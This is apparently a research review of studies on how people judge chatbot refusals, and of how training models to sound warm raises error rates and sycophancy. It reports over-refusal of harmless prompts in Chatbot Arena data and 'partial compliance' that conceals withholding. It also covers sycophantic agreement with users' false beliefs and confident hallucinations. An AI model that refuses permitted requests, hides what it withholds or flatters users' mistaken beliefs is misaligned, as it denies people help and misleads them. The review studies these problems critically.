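Researchers first compared different ways of refusing. Wester and colleagues (2024) tested several in *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that brief denials with no further information particularly frustrated people, who also found them less useful, appropriate and relevant than refusals that gave more information. These comparisons ranked refusals against one another, not against the answers most people hope for when they ask a chatbot something.

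Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, compared refusals with answers using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two AI models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a classifier on them that was right 88% of the time, and used it to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons. The labels separated "ethical" refusals, which arise from concerns about safety, law or decency, from "technical" ones, which arise from a lack of information or ability.

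| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model answered, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%. Ethical refusals still did worse after Pasch controlled for which models were competing, how long the replies were and how closely they matched the prompt.

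Ethical refusals did worse in the votes than technical ones. Pasch had considered the opposite prediction, that people would respect an ethical refusal as a responsible safeguard and see a technical one as incompetence. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals seem patronising because they imply a judgement of the user. That may be right, but the votes could have other explanations.

Pasch labels a refusal "ethical" based on the model's apparent motive, whatever words it used. If someone asks how to hack a computer and the model replies that it is sorry but cannot help with that request, Pasch counts the refusal as ethical. The same refusal would count as bare in Li and colleagues' coding scheme, because it gives no reason. People may therefore penalize ethical refusals partly because some of them are unexplained.

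The competing answers may also have differed in quality. A model with no access to live data might refuse to give today's gold price, and a competing model that gives one anyway has probably made it up. A voter who notices this has a good reason to choose the technical refusal. When a model refuses on ethical grounds, the competing answer is more often useful to the user.

Many of the ethical refusals also look like over-refusals. OpenAI's automatic filter for harmful content flagged only 30% of the prompts that were refused, and the rest included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% when the filter had flagged the prompt, compared with 7% and 55% when it had not. People were somewhat more tolerant of refusals that had an obvious justification, but they still preferred the other reply more often than the refusal.

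People seem to mind a moral remark much less if they also get help. Pasch separately counted replies that raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task, such as one that discouraged gambling before supplying a betting formula. These won 27% of the time against normal answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. The two kinds of reply answered different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that voters objected mainly to the lack of an answer.

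The win rate of ethical refusals was 9 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of length. People may have liked the reasons and alternatives that long refusals tend to contain, but Pasch measured only the number of characters.

We can't tell from these votes which model the voters thought was more honest. A voter might consider the refusing model more principled and still choose the other because it did the task. The votes also predate the early 2026 models, some of which word their refusals differently, so the size of the penalty for refusing may have changed.

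### Does it matter why the user is asking?

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied the refusal and the user's motive separately. They gave 480 people in the US eight requests each, with a motive to imagine for every request. The requests themselves looked innocent. One request was for classic jokes, and the imagined motive was either to put them in a light-hearted coffee table book or to rework them into something offensive.

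The participants then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance. It was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a related topic, or what the researchers call partial compliance, which means giving vague, general information on the topic without admitting that anything is missing.

Average satisfaction was 5.5 out of 7 for full answers and 2.1 for flat refusals. Adding an explanation or a redirection to a refusal raised it only to 2.8, while partial compliance raised it to 4.1.

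Participants also rated how appropriate each reply was "from an ethical standpoint", taking their motive into account. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than detecting intent. They also conclude that what models do shapes what people believe models should do.

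The tiny figure for motive is misleading, however, because it averages over two opposite effects. The coefficients that Zheng and colleagues publish imply these average ratings of ethical appropriateness, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with explanation | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
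| Flat refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

When participants played someone with a malicious motive, they rated full answers slightly less appropriate and flat refusals about one point more appropriate. Full answers made up half of all the replies, so the two effects nearly cancelled out overall.

Zheng and colleagues say instead that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on individual interaction coefficients, which are hard to interpret in this experiment. A participant's motive and whether the chatbot refused together determine the participant's experimental group, so the statistical model includes the same information twice. Adding the coefficients avoids this problem, and the sums match the simpler averages reported elsewhere in the paper.

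Participants thought a full answer more appropriate than any refusal, even when the person asking had a malicious motive. The requests included questions about how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet, and the researchers had screened every reply for harmful content. Someone planning a speech against vaccines gains little from an accurate account of how they work. The result therefore doesn't show that people approve of a chatbot that gives dangerous help.

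It also does not show that the replies changed anyone's view of what a chatbot ought to do. Participants rated the reply in front of them, so it is no surprise that different replies got different ratings. They also answered a separate question about how far the chatbot should have complied, which is closer to a belief about what is right. Zheng and colleagues used those answers mainly to predict other ratings. To support their claim, they would need to show that people who had just received a refusal came to think that refusing was correct.

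### The refusal that doesn't look like one

The success of partial compliance suggests that users may not recognise honesty. Participants rated how open each reply seemed about what the AI had decided to disclose. Full answers averaged about 5.4, partial compliance 4.4, refusals with an explanation 4.3 and flat refusals 2.7. The researchers had designed partial compliance to hide that the AI was withholding something, yet people found it about as transparent as a refusal that admitted this and gave a reason.

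Participants could hardly have told whether a vague answer was a refusal or just a poor answer. If the woman with the blood pressure tablets asked about halving her dose and got three pleasant sentences on how doctors adjust medication, she might think the chatbot had told her all it could. She would have less reason to call a pharmacist than if it had openly refused.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude rules out this kind of reply, because Claude must not pretend to be doing its best while holding back. A model can still give general information and say plainly what it has left out. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance to exclude any such admission, so their experiment doesn't show how much less satisfying an honest version would be, or what people would think of the chatbot's integrity if they later found out what it had kept from them.

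### A false answer or no answer

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the alternative to a refusal was a good answer. In practice, a model that doesn't refuse may hallucinate, meaning it gives a fluent answer that is false or invented. Nahar and colleagues compared how people reacted to true answers, false answers and refusals in a single session.

The researchers recruited 599 people in the US, nearly three-quarters of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant saw 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, one at a time, each followed by an AI reply that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been used to write in advance. Every question had a true answer and a believable false one, each two short sentences long. For example, one question was whether US lawyers may lie for their clients. The true answer was no, and the false one was that they can sometimes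 bend the truth.

One group saw no refusals and got nine true and nine false answers. Two groups saw two refusals and another two saw four, and the rest of their answers were half true and half false. In every refusal, the AI said it was unable to answer. In one of the two groups at each refusal frequency, it also said that it had not found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

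Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5:

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | none |
| Two refusals, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. But they could partly tell that the false answers were wrong, rating their accuracy at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 3.9 for true answers.

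These results don't establish that people would rather be misinformed than refused. A rating of 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so participants thought the false answers might well be right, and nobody told them otherwise until the end. They also had no use for the answers, so a false one did them no harm. The woman with the tablets would presumably feel differently about a false answer if she had acted on it and become ill.

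When refusals were rare, explaining them made a clear difference, raising satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were more frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for a system that repeatedly fails to answer. Repeating the explanations may also have weakened their effect, since a reason repeated word for word can start to look like an excuse. People who saw two refusals read each of the two explanations once, while those who saw four read each of them twice. An experiment with four different explanations could separate the effect of repeated explanations from that of frequent refusals.

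People found even the rare, explained refusals much less satisfying than false answers. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower in the group that saw two explained refusals (3.21) than in the group that saw none (3.38).

At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on qualities such as likeable, competent and trustworthy, and said whether they intended to use it again. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. People could therefore be very dissatisfied with a refusal without thinking less of the system. The ratings don't measure integrity separately, because participants who rated the system highly on one quality tended to do so on all of them, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score.

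Participants who particularly disliked uncertainty were an exception. Psychologists call this trait the need for cognitive closure, and the researchers measured it with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Among people one standard deviation above the average on this trait, the system that never refused scored 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. These people were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below the average.

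### Does refusing make the other answers more believable?

Nahar and colleagues tested whether people trust a system's answers more if it admits when it can't answer, as clients might with an adviser who sometimes says "I don't know". They compared accuracy ratings for the same answers across the five groups and found no significant differences. Participants also did not think that a system that refused was more confident in its answers. The researchers conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as good judgement.

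In this experiment, refusals replaced true and false answers in equal numbers, so exactly half of the answers the system gave were false whether it refused never, twice or four times. Its refusals were therefore no evidence that its other answers were any better, and participants who gave it no extra credit for refusing were right.

A fairer test would include a system that refused mostly when its answer would have been false. If it had nine true and nine false answers available and withheld four of the false ones, nine of its remaining 14 answers, or 64%, would be true. People who believed those answers no more than the answers of a system that was right half the time would be missing a useful signal. However, they would need some way to notice the difference, such as learning afterwards which answers were right.

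### Do people see refusal as a sign of integrity?

Nahar and colleagues asked about integrity directly in one of nine statements at the end of the experiment. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they see it as a sign of integrity when AI systems refuse to answer. The average was 3.03, almost exactly at the midpoint, but the standard deviation was 1.31, so many people agreed and many disagreed.

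Two other statements drew more agreement, averaging 3.72 for the view that it is reassuring when AI systems acknowledge their limits instead of guessing, and 4.12 for the view that refusing is more ethical than risking false information. These two figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper marks all three statements as reverse-coded but doesn't make clear whether the averages are from before or after the reversal. Reversing the integrity average would only change it from 3.03 to 2.97, but reversing the other two would turn agreement into disagreement, which seems unlikely given the statements' wording.

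If the figures are the original answers, people thought that refusing was more ethical but were much less sure that it was a sign of integrity. These views are compatible, because someone who thinks the machine refused because its developer built it to could approve of the refusal without crediting the machine with any principles.

The statement about integrity also had little connection with the complaints about refusals. The researchers combined six other statements, such as that refusals are frustrating or a sign of failure, into one score because people's answers to them were closely related. The integrity statement had a loading of only 0.16 on the common factor behind those six, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Someone's annoyance at refusals is therefore a poor guide to whether they see integrity in them. This is a good reason not to treat satisfaction ratings or Chatbot Arena votes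 as a measure of integrity.

One survey item can't settle the matter, particularly one about AI systems in general. Participants had also just seen either refusals based on a lack of information or no refusals at all. A chatbot that says it can't find enough information is showing some honesty, but it is admitting a limit to its competence rather than refusing on moral grounds.

### Harshness that fits the offence

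Research on robots comes closer to studying moral stands, because the robots in these experiments object to requests. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams predicted that a refusal would work best if its threat to the person's face (their public self-image) matched the seriousness of the request.

In one study, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot either asks whether the student is sure about making such a request or rebukes the student. Its rebuke to the wallet request is: "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

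Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the request for a hint, and only this combination clearly made the robot less likeable than before. The rebuke seemed about right for the wallet. There was weaker evidence that participants found the question too mild for the wallet, but asking it did not make the robot noticeably less likeable. The researchers conclude that a robot should err on the side of gentleness, which is sensible advice if the robot needs to be liked. But a robot that responds mildly to a proposed theft might still seem unprincipled, and the study could not have detected this because it did not measure trust or integrity.

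Participants also rated how acceptable it would be for the robot to obey. Their ratings depended on the request, and the robot's reply had no meaningful effect. This measure is much closer than Zheng and colleagues' to a belief about what a machine ought to do. However, both replies expressed disapproval, and seeing the robot open the wallet might have had more influence.

In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) used a wider range of offences and replies. They recruited 31 people from a university, who each played a member of a team building a circuit with a robot. While a teammate called Sam was out of the room, the participant asked the robot to cheat on the task, agree that Sam was unqualified, play a harmless prank and, most seriously, tamper with the code that Sam needed to collect payment.

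The robot had four ways to respond, which the researchers took from politeness theory:

| Style | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Blunt | Said that the request was absolutely wrong and unacceptable |
| Formal | Apologised and said that the team does not ask for such things |
| Familiar | Called the participant a friend and joked about getting into trouble |
| Vague | Expressed surprise without saying no |

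Participants expected the robot to adjust its politeness but did not want it to copy every form of human tact. They found direct, formal language more effective and more appropriate than indirect, informal language. A person might use a joke or a hint to let a friend back down without embarrassment, but a hint from a robot can leave people unsure whether it has refused. A robot that calls someone a friend is also claiming a relationship that doesn't exist.

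This seems to conflict with the success of partial compliance, which is about as indirect as a refusal can be, but the two experiments measured different things. Zheng and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were as users seeking information, while Mott and colleagues asked whether the robot had dealt well with a breach of the rules. A vague reply may satisfy someone who wants an answer, but it is a poor way to stop a person from taking a colleague's pay.

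The robot studies also suggest why moral refusals did so badly in Chatbot Arena. If most of the prompts were harmless, as OpenAI's filter implies, then a refusal that called them inappropriate was like the rebuke for asking for a hint. Li and colleagues worried that chatbots' refusals sound morally superior, and these results support that concern for minor requests, but they don't support softening every refusal.

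### When refusing raises trust

People strongly approve of refusals in some situations. *When Robots Say No* includes a survey of 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, who read ten short stories about risky commands. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it to lift safely. The robot either obeys, refuses because someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly.

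Participants rated their trust in the robot at 2.84 out of 7 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused out of concern, and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Compared with obeying, both responses raised trust by more than three points, about as much as flat refusals lowered satisfaction in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The danger in the stories was obvious, while the requests Zheng and colleagues used looked innocent. Every refusal in the stories came with a reason or an alternative, so participants never rated a refusal that had neither. The participants were also onlookers who lost nothing when the robot disobeyed the supervisor, and the supervisor might have rated it lower than they did.

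People may also have trusted the robot highly without thinking it had principles. A robot that picks up an overloaded crate shows poor judgement, and people could distrust it for that reason alone. The survey had only one question about trust, so its results can't show whether people were judging the robot's integrity or its competence.

Moral dilemmas offer a clearer test of principle, because the person who refuses gives up a benefit to keep to a rule. In Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), participants judged people who said it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save several as more moral and trustworthy than those who accepted the sacrifice, and entrusted them with more money in economic games. A likely reason is that someone who won't sacrifice one person for a greater total benefit seems less likely to betray a partner when betrayal would bring more benefit overall.

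In a 2025 study by Myers and Everett, participants trusted both human and AI advisers less when the advisers recommended sacrificing someone for the greater good. Participants also trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones overall, and expected AI to favour the greater good. An AI that refuses to endorse a sacrifice may therefore gain some trust, but it starts with less than a human adviser does.

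Findings from these dilemmas may not apply to a chatbot that refuses a request, because the chatbot disappoints the person who is judging it. In the dilemmas, the adviser refuses to harm someone else, and the person judging loses nothing. The closest match would be a user who asks for help harming a third party, such as by getting Sam's payment code. The woman who wants to halve her dose is risking only her own health, so she may see the refusal as interference. If people trust those who refuse to sacrifice someone because they feel safe with them, that trust should carry over better to refusals that protect other people.

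### How to test whether a moral refusal earns trust

None of these studies had people rate the integrity of a chatbot that had just refused them on moral grounds. The evidence on satisfaction is fairly strong. In both votes and experiments, people prefer answers to refusals and usually prefer explained refusals to unexplained ones. The evidence on integrity consists of one general survey item and indirect evidence from robots and dilemmas. The studies also did not test whether a moral refusal makes people believe a chatbot's later answers or act on them. Nahar and colleagues' result on belief concerns refusals that cited no moral reason.

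An experiment could fill the gap by randomly varying the reason a chatbot gives for refusing the same request. Participants would make a request that a chatbot might reasonably refuse, and the chatbot would give no reason, say that it lacks information, cite its provider's rules, or explain the harm that could result. Some requests would put only the user at risk, and others would endanger someone else. Random assignment would let the researchers separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the request, which Chatbot Arena votes don't allow. Another group could watch the conversations without taking part, to show how much people's judgments depend on being the person refused.

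Afterwards, participants would rate their satisfaction and, separately, how sincere and principled the chatbot seemed, using Malle and Ullman's scale. They would also answer questions about its benevolence. The chatbot would then give advice on an unrelated question with a small sum of money at stake, and the researchers would record who followed it. This would show whether a refusal affects how much people rely on the chatbot as well as what they think of it.

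The study would need about 1,400 people, or twice that with the onlookers included. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups requires about 175 people in each, and combining the four reasons with the two kinds of victim makes eight groups.

The researchers should also ask participants beforehand whether they think a chatbot ought to refuse such requests. Perceived integrity depends on whether people accept the principle behind a refusal, so the same refusal could raise ratings among people who agree with it and lower them among people who don't. These reactions could offset each other and produce an average near the midpoint, like the one Nahar and colleagues found.

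## Are warmer systems more reliable?

A chatbot's friendly manner doesn't mean its answers are right. In one large experiment, training five models to sound warmer made all of them less accurate. Later research suggests that the training data caused some of this loss and that developers can avoid much of it.

### How five models learned to sound warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, balanced across factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals, and other exchanges. GPT-4o then rewrote the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. The researchers instructed it to keep every fact, validate the user's feelings, and add empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we". These instructions appear in the preprint *Training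 language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals.

They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. The fine-tuned models scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth, and people also rated them as warmer.

The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions from four datasets. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Disinfo tests whether it will promote conspiracy theories. MedQA contains medical exam questions. The researchers reworded these to sound like messages from users, for example about a brother's symptoms. The researchers used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the other datasets.

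The models gave open-ended answers, which GPT-4o marked right or wrong. The researchers checked a sample of these marks against human marks. They counted refusals as correct on Disinfo, where declining to spread a conspiracy theory is a good answer, and left them out of the results for the other datasets.

### How many more errors the warm models made

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.43 points.

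The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling or an attitude towards the chatbot, and others stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models did on the same messages:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
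|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were also less accurate when messages contained false beliefs, so the warm models' error rates on those messages rose by more than the table shows. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example of the errors. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

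Suppose a model gets 20 out of 100 plain questions wrong. With the average increase, its warm version would get about 27 wrong. Someone who takes warmth as a sign of honesty may also check the warm version less often. If she looks up half of the original model's answers at random, she will catch about 10 of its 20 errors and believe the other 10. If she looks up only a quarter of the warm model's answers, she will catch about 7 of its 27 errors and believe the other 20, twice as many as with the original model.

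Warmth is much less informative about accuracy when someone is comparing different products. The experiment compared the warm and original versions of each model, but accuracy also differed widely between models. On plain questions, for example, the warm GPT-4o still made fewer errors than the original Llama-8b.

### Why the headlines gave other figures

The paper's abstract gives the increase in error rates as 10 to 30 percentage points, but most of the average increases are below 10, and the highest is 12.1. Ibrahim and colleagues don't say in the main text which conditions the range covers. The range probably describes particular models under the conditions that affected them most.

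Press reports made the figures harder to interpret. Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, gave the "overall" increase as 10 to 30 points, then listed the four smaller averages. Neuroscience News' *"Warm" AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie* changed the points to percentages and said warm chatbots were 10 to 30 percent more likely to make factual errors. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their own announcement that the training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

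These descriptions aren't equivalent. In the example above, the error rate rises by about 7 percentage points, which means 37% more errors but only 9% fewer correct answers. Across the four question sets, the average relative increase in errors was 60%, because a few extra mistakes make a large relative difference when a model made very few to begin with. The average relative increase is therefore larger than "10 to 30 percent more likely" suggests, and the average absolute increase is less than 10 percentage points.

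### Did warmth cause the errors?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not made them generally less capable. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A tester who looked only at refusals would have seen no sign that the models were giving worse medical answers.

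The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. If the conversations or the training procedure had made the warm models less reliable, they should have done the same to the cold models.

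Finally, the researchers told three of the original models to be warm, without training them further. This also tended to increase errors, though less than training did, and less consistently. The largest drops in accuracy were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when users stated false beliefs.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that a comparison was missing. Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the original replies without changing their tone. Shi and colleagues did this with three small models and trained other copies on warm rewrites of the same replies. Averaging their published scores for the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

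| Test | Trained on the original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the unchanged replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the loss was a mismatch between the training data and the tests, rather than warmth. The training data consisted of long conversations, while the tests mostly used single questions.

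That conclusion is too strong for the larger models in the first study. The cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o were trained on the same mismatched conversations and kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues' models had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Llama-8b's drop in general knowledge suggests that small models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as in the first study, and tested them on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. A model that picks the right option from a list might still give a less truthful answer in its own words.

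The results from the cold models are also inconclusive, because a concise style might itself improve accuracy and hide any damage the training caused. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train large models on the original, warm and cold versions of the same replies.

The warm rewrites may have taught the models to agree with users as well as to be friendly, since the instructions included validating the user's feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings might also validate beliefs. This would explain why the warm models did worst when users were sad or mistaken. It would also affect how people judge a chatbot's character, because agreement raises ratings of integrity more than friendly wording does.

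Other experiments suggest that warmth and agreement are linked but separable. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an old model, Llama 2 7B, as it chose between answers. Making the model warmer barely changed its sycophancy score, which was already close to the maximum (85.0 before and 84.5 after). Making it less sycophantic cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. When the researchers separated the two patterns of activity and adjusted both, sycophancy stayed down at 51.5 and warmth partly recovered, to 43.

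In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters endorsed users' opinions more often. The largest model showed the opposite pattern. Most of the models also agreed less often when playing a character than when acting as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of opinions as an ordinary assistant, but with only 5% on average when playing a character. Many of the opinions had no correct answer, so agreement with them is a poor measure of accuracy.

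### Can a model be warm and accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm reduces its accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together in training, or using examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

Shi and colleagues came close to this by training their models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even when every reply was warm. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, for example, did not change.

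But Shi and colleagues also found that the three warm models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. When the researchers instead varied the tone by subject, using warmth only for emotional support, one model's score rose by 20 points and the others fell by 8 and 6. A model can therefore keep its factual knowledge while becoming less likely to state it under pressure, and constant warmth seems to make this worse.

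The models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested are much older than those in use in late 2026. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) examined eight newer models in September. Another AI system played a user who tried to win the model's agreement over five messages, for instance by insisting or appealing to experience. An automated judge then decided whether the model had been sycophantic. In a separate set of conversations, the judge decided whether the model had been cold, meaning that the model ignored or distorted what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

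With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first reversed this. The researchers then wrote instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, and tried them on four of the models. Here are the failure rates for two of them:

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
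|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Newer models can evidently become much less sycophantic without turning cold. With the combined instructions, they were still more sycophantic than when told to put accuracy first, so asking for warmth did make them somewhat more sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, which may make the result look better than it is. They also designed the conversations to provoke failures, so ordinary users should see fewer of them.

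In an announcement quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI said that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The change was small, adding phrases such as "Good question", and OpenAI did not mention accuracy in the announcement.

A large developer can test a new personality and withdraw it if it causes harm. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about companies that make companion or counselling apps, which they expect will keep using simple fine-tuning like that in the study. Those apps also attract sad and lonely users, for whom the warm models made the most extra errors. But the experiment may exaggerate the everyday risk, since people may not often share something personal while asking a factual question.

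Ibrahim told Dolan the lesson for users is that warmth "isn't a signal of reliability". She also said she was not asking for colder chatbots.

### Confident wording and long explanations

People also judge an answer by how sure it sounds and how fully the chatbot explains it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people in the US saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, mostly with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most lacked the expertise to judge the multiple-choice questions themselves, and the researchers told those who saw trivia questions not to look anything up.

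With the models' normal explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they would have rated the correct one higher about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence (the probability a model assigns to its own answer) scored 75 to 78% on the same measure, so the explanations left out useful information about how reliable the answers were.

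The researchers then varied whether the models' answers were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants sensibly gave lower estimates when the wording was less sure. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

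People therefore respond to expressions of doubt, which would be useful if models expressed doubt at the right times. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Wrong with Confidence*, using five freely downloadable models and 142 factual questions. Each model answered two versions of every question, one complete and one missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no chief named. Two of the researchers marked the answers and noted whether each contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might".

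Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A hedge is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss 75% of the errors. If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random and used hedging to guess which was wrong, you would be correct 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

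Missing details made little difference to how sure the models sounded. They asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions. But they hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Sadi and colleagues link this to an argument that common tests encourage guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more credit than a wrong answer.

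*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models' wording also matches their internal confidence only weakly. Researchers estimate that confidence by asking a model the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers conflict. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A high score would not guarantee accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong.

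Some newer models write out their reasoning before answering, but the wording of that reasoning may not be a better guide to accuracy. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for phrases associated with high confidence in three such models and found that many were only weakly related to accuracy. A few phrases were associated with lower confidence but higher accuracy, perhaps because they marked more careful reasoning.

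Hedges are even harder to interpret because people also use them to be polite, and a chatbot trained on their writing may do the same. If the chatbot tells the woman with the blood pressure tablets that her dizziness "might" come from the new drug, she can't tell whether the evidence is uncertain or the wording is just polite.

Steyvers and colleagues tested a possible solution by looking only at cases where a model's wording happened to match its internal confidence. In those cases, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer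 was doubtful did not help participants find a better one, but the woman with the tablets could ask a pharmacist.

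## Does refusing well show that a system is safe?

A good refusal in chat is evidence that a system withholds some kinds of dangerous help, but weak evidence of anything more. When the chatbot declined to tell the woman with the blood pressure tablets whether to halve her dose, she might have concluded that it had judged her request sensibly, that it knew the limits of its knowledge, or that its actions would match its words. She might even have trusted it to manage her repeat prescriptions unsupervised. Researchers have evidence on each of these points, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

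### Judgement about the request

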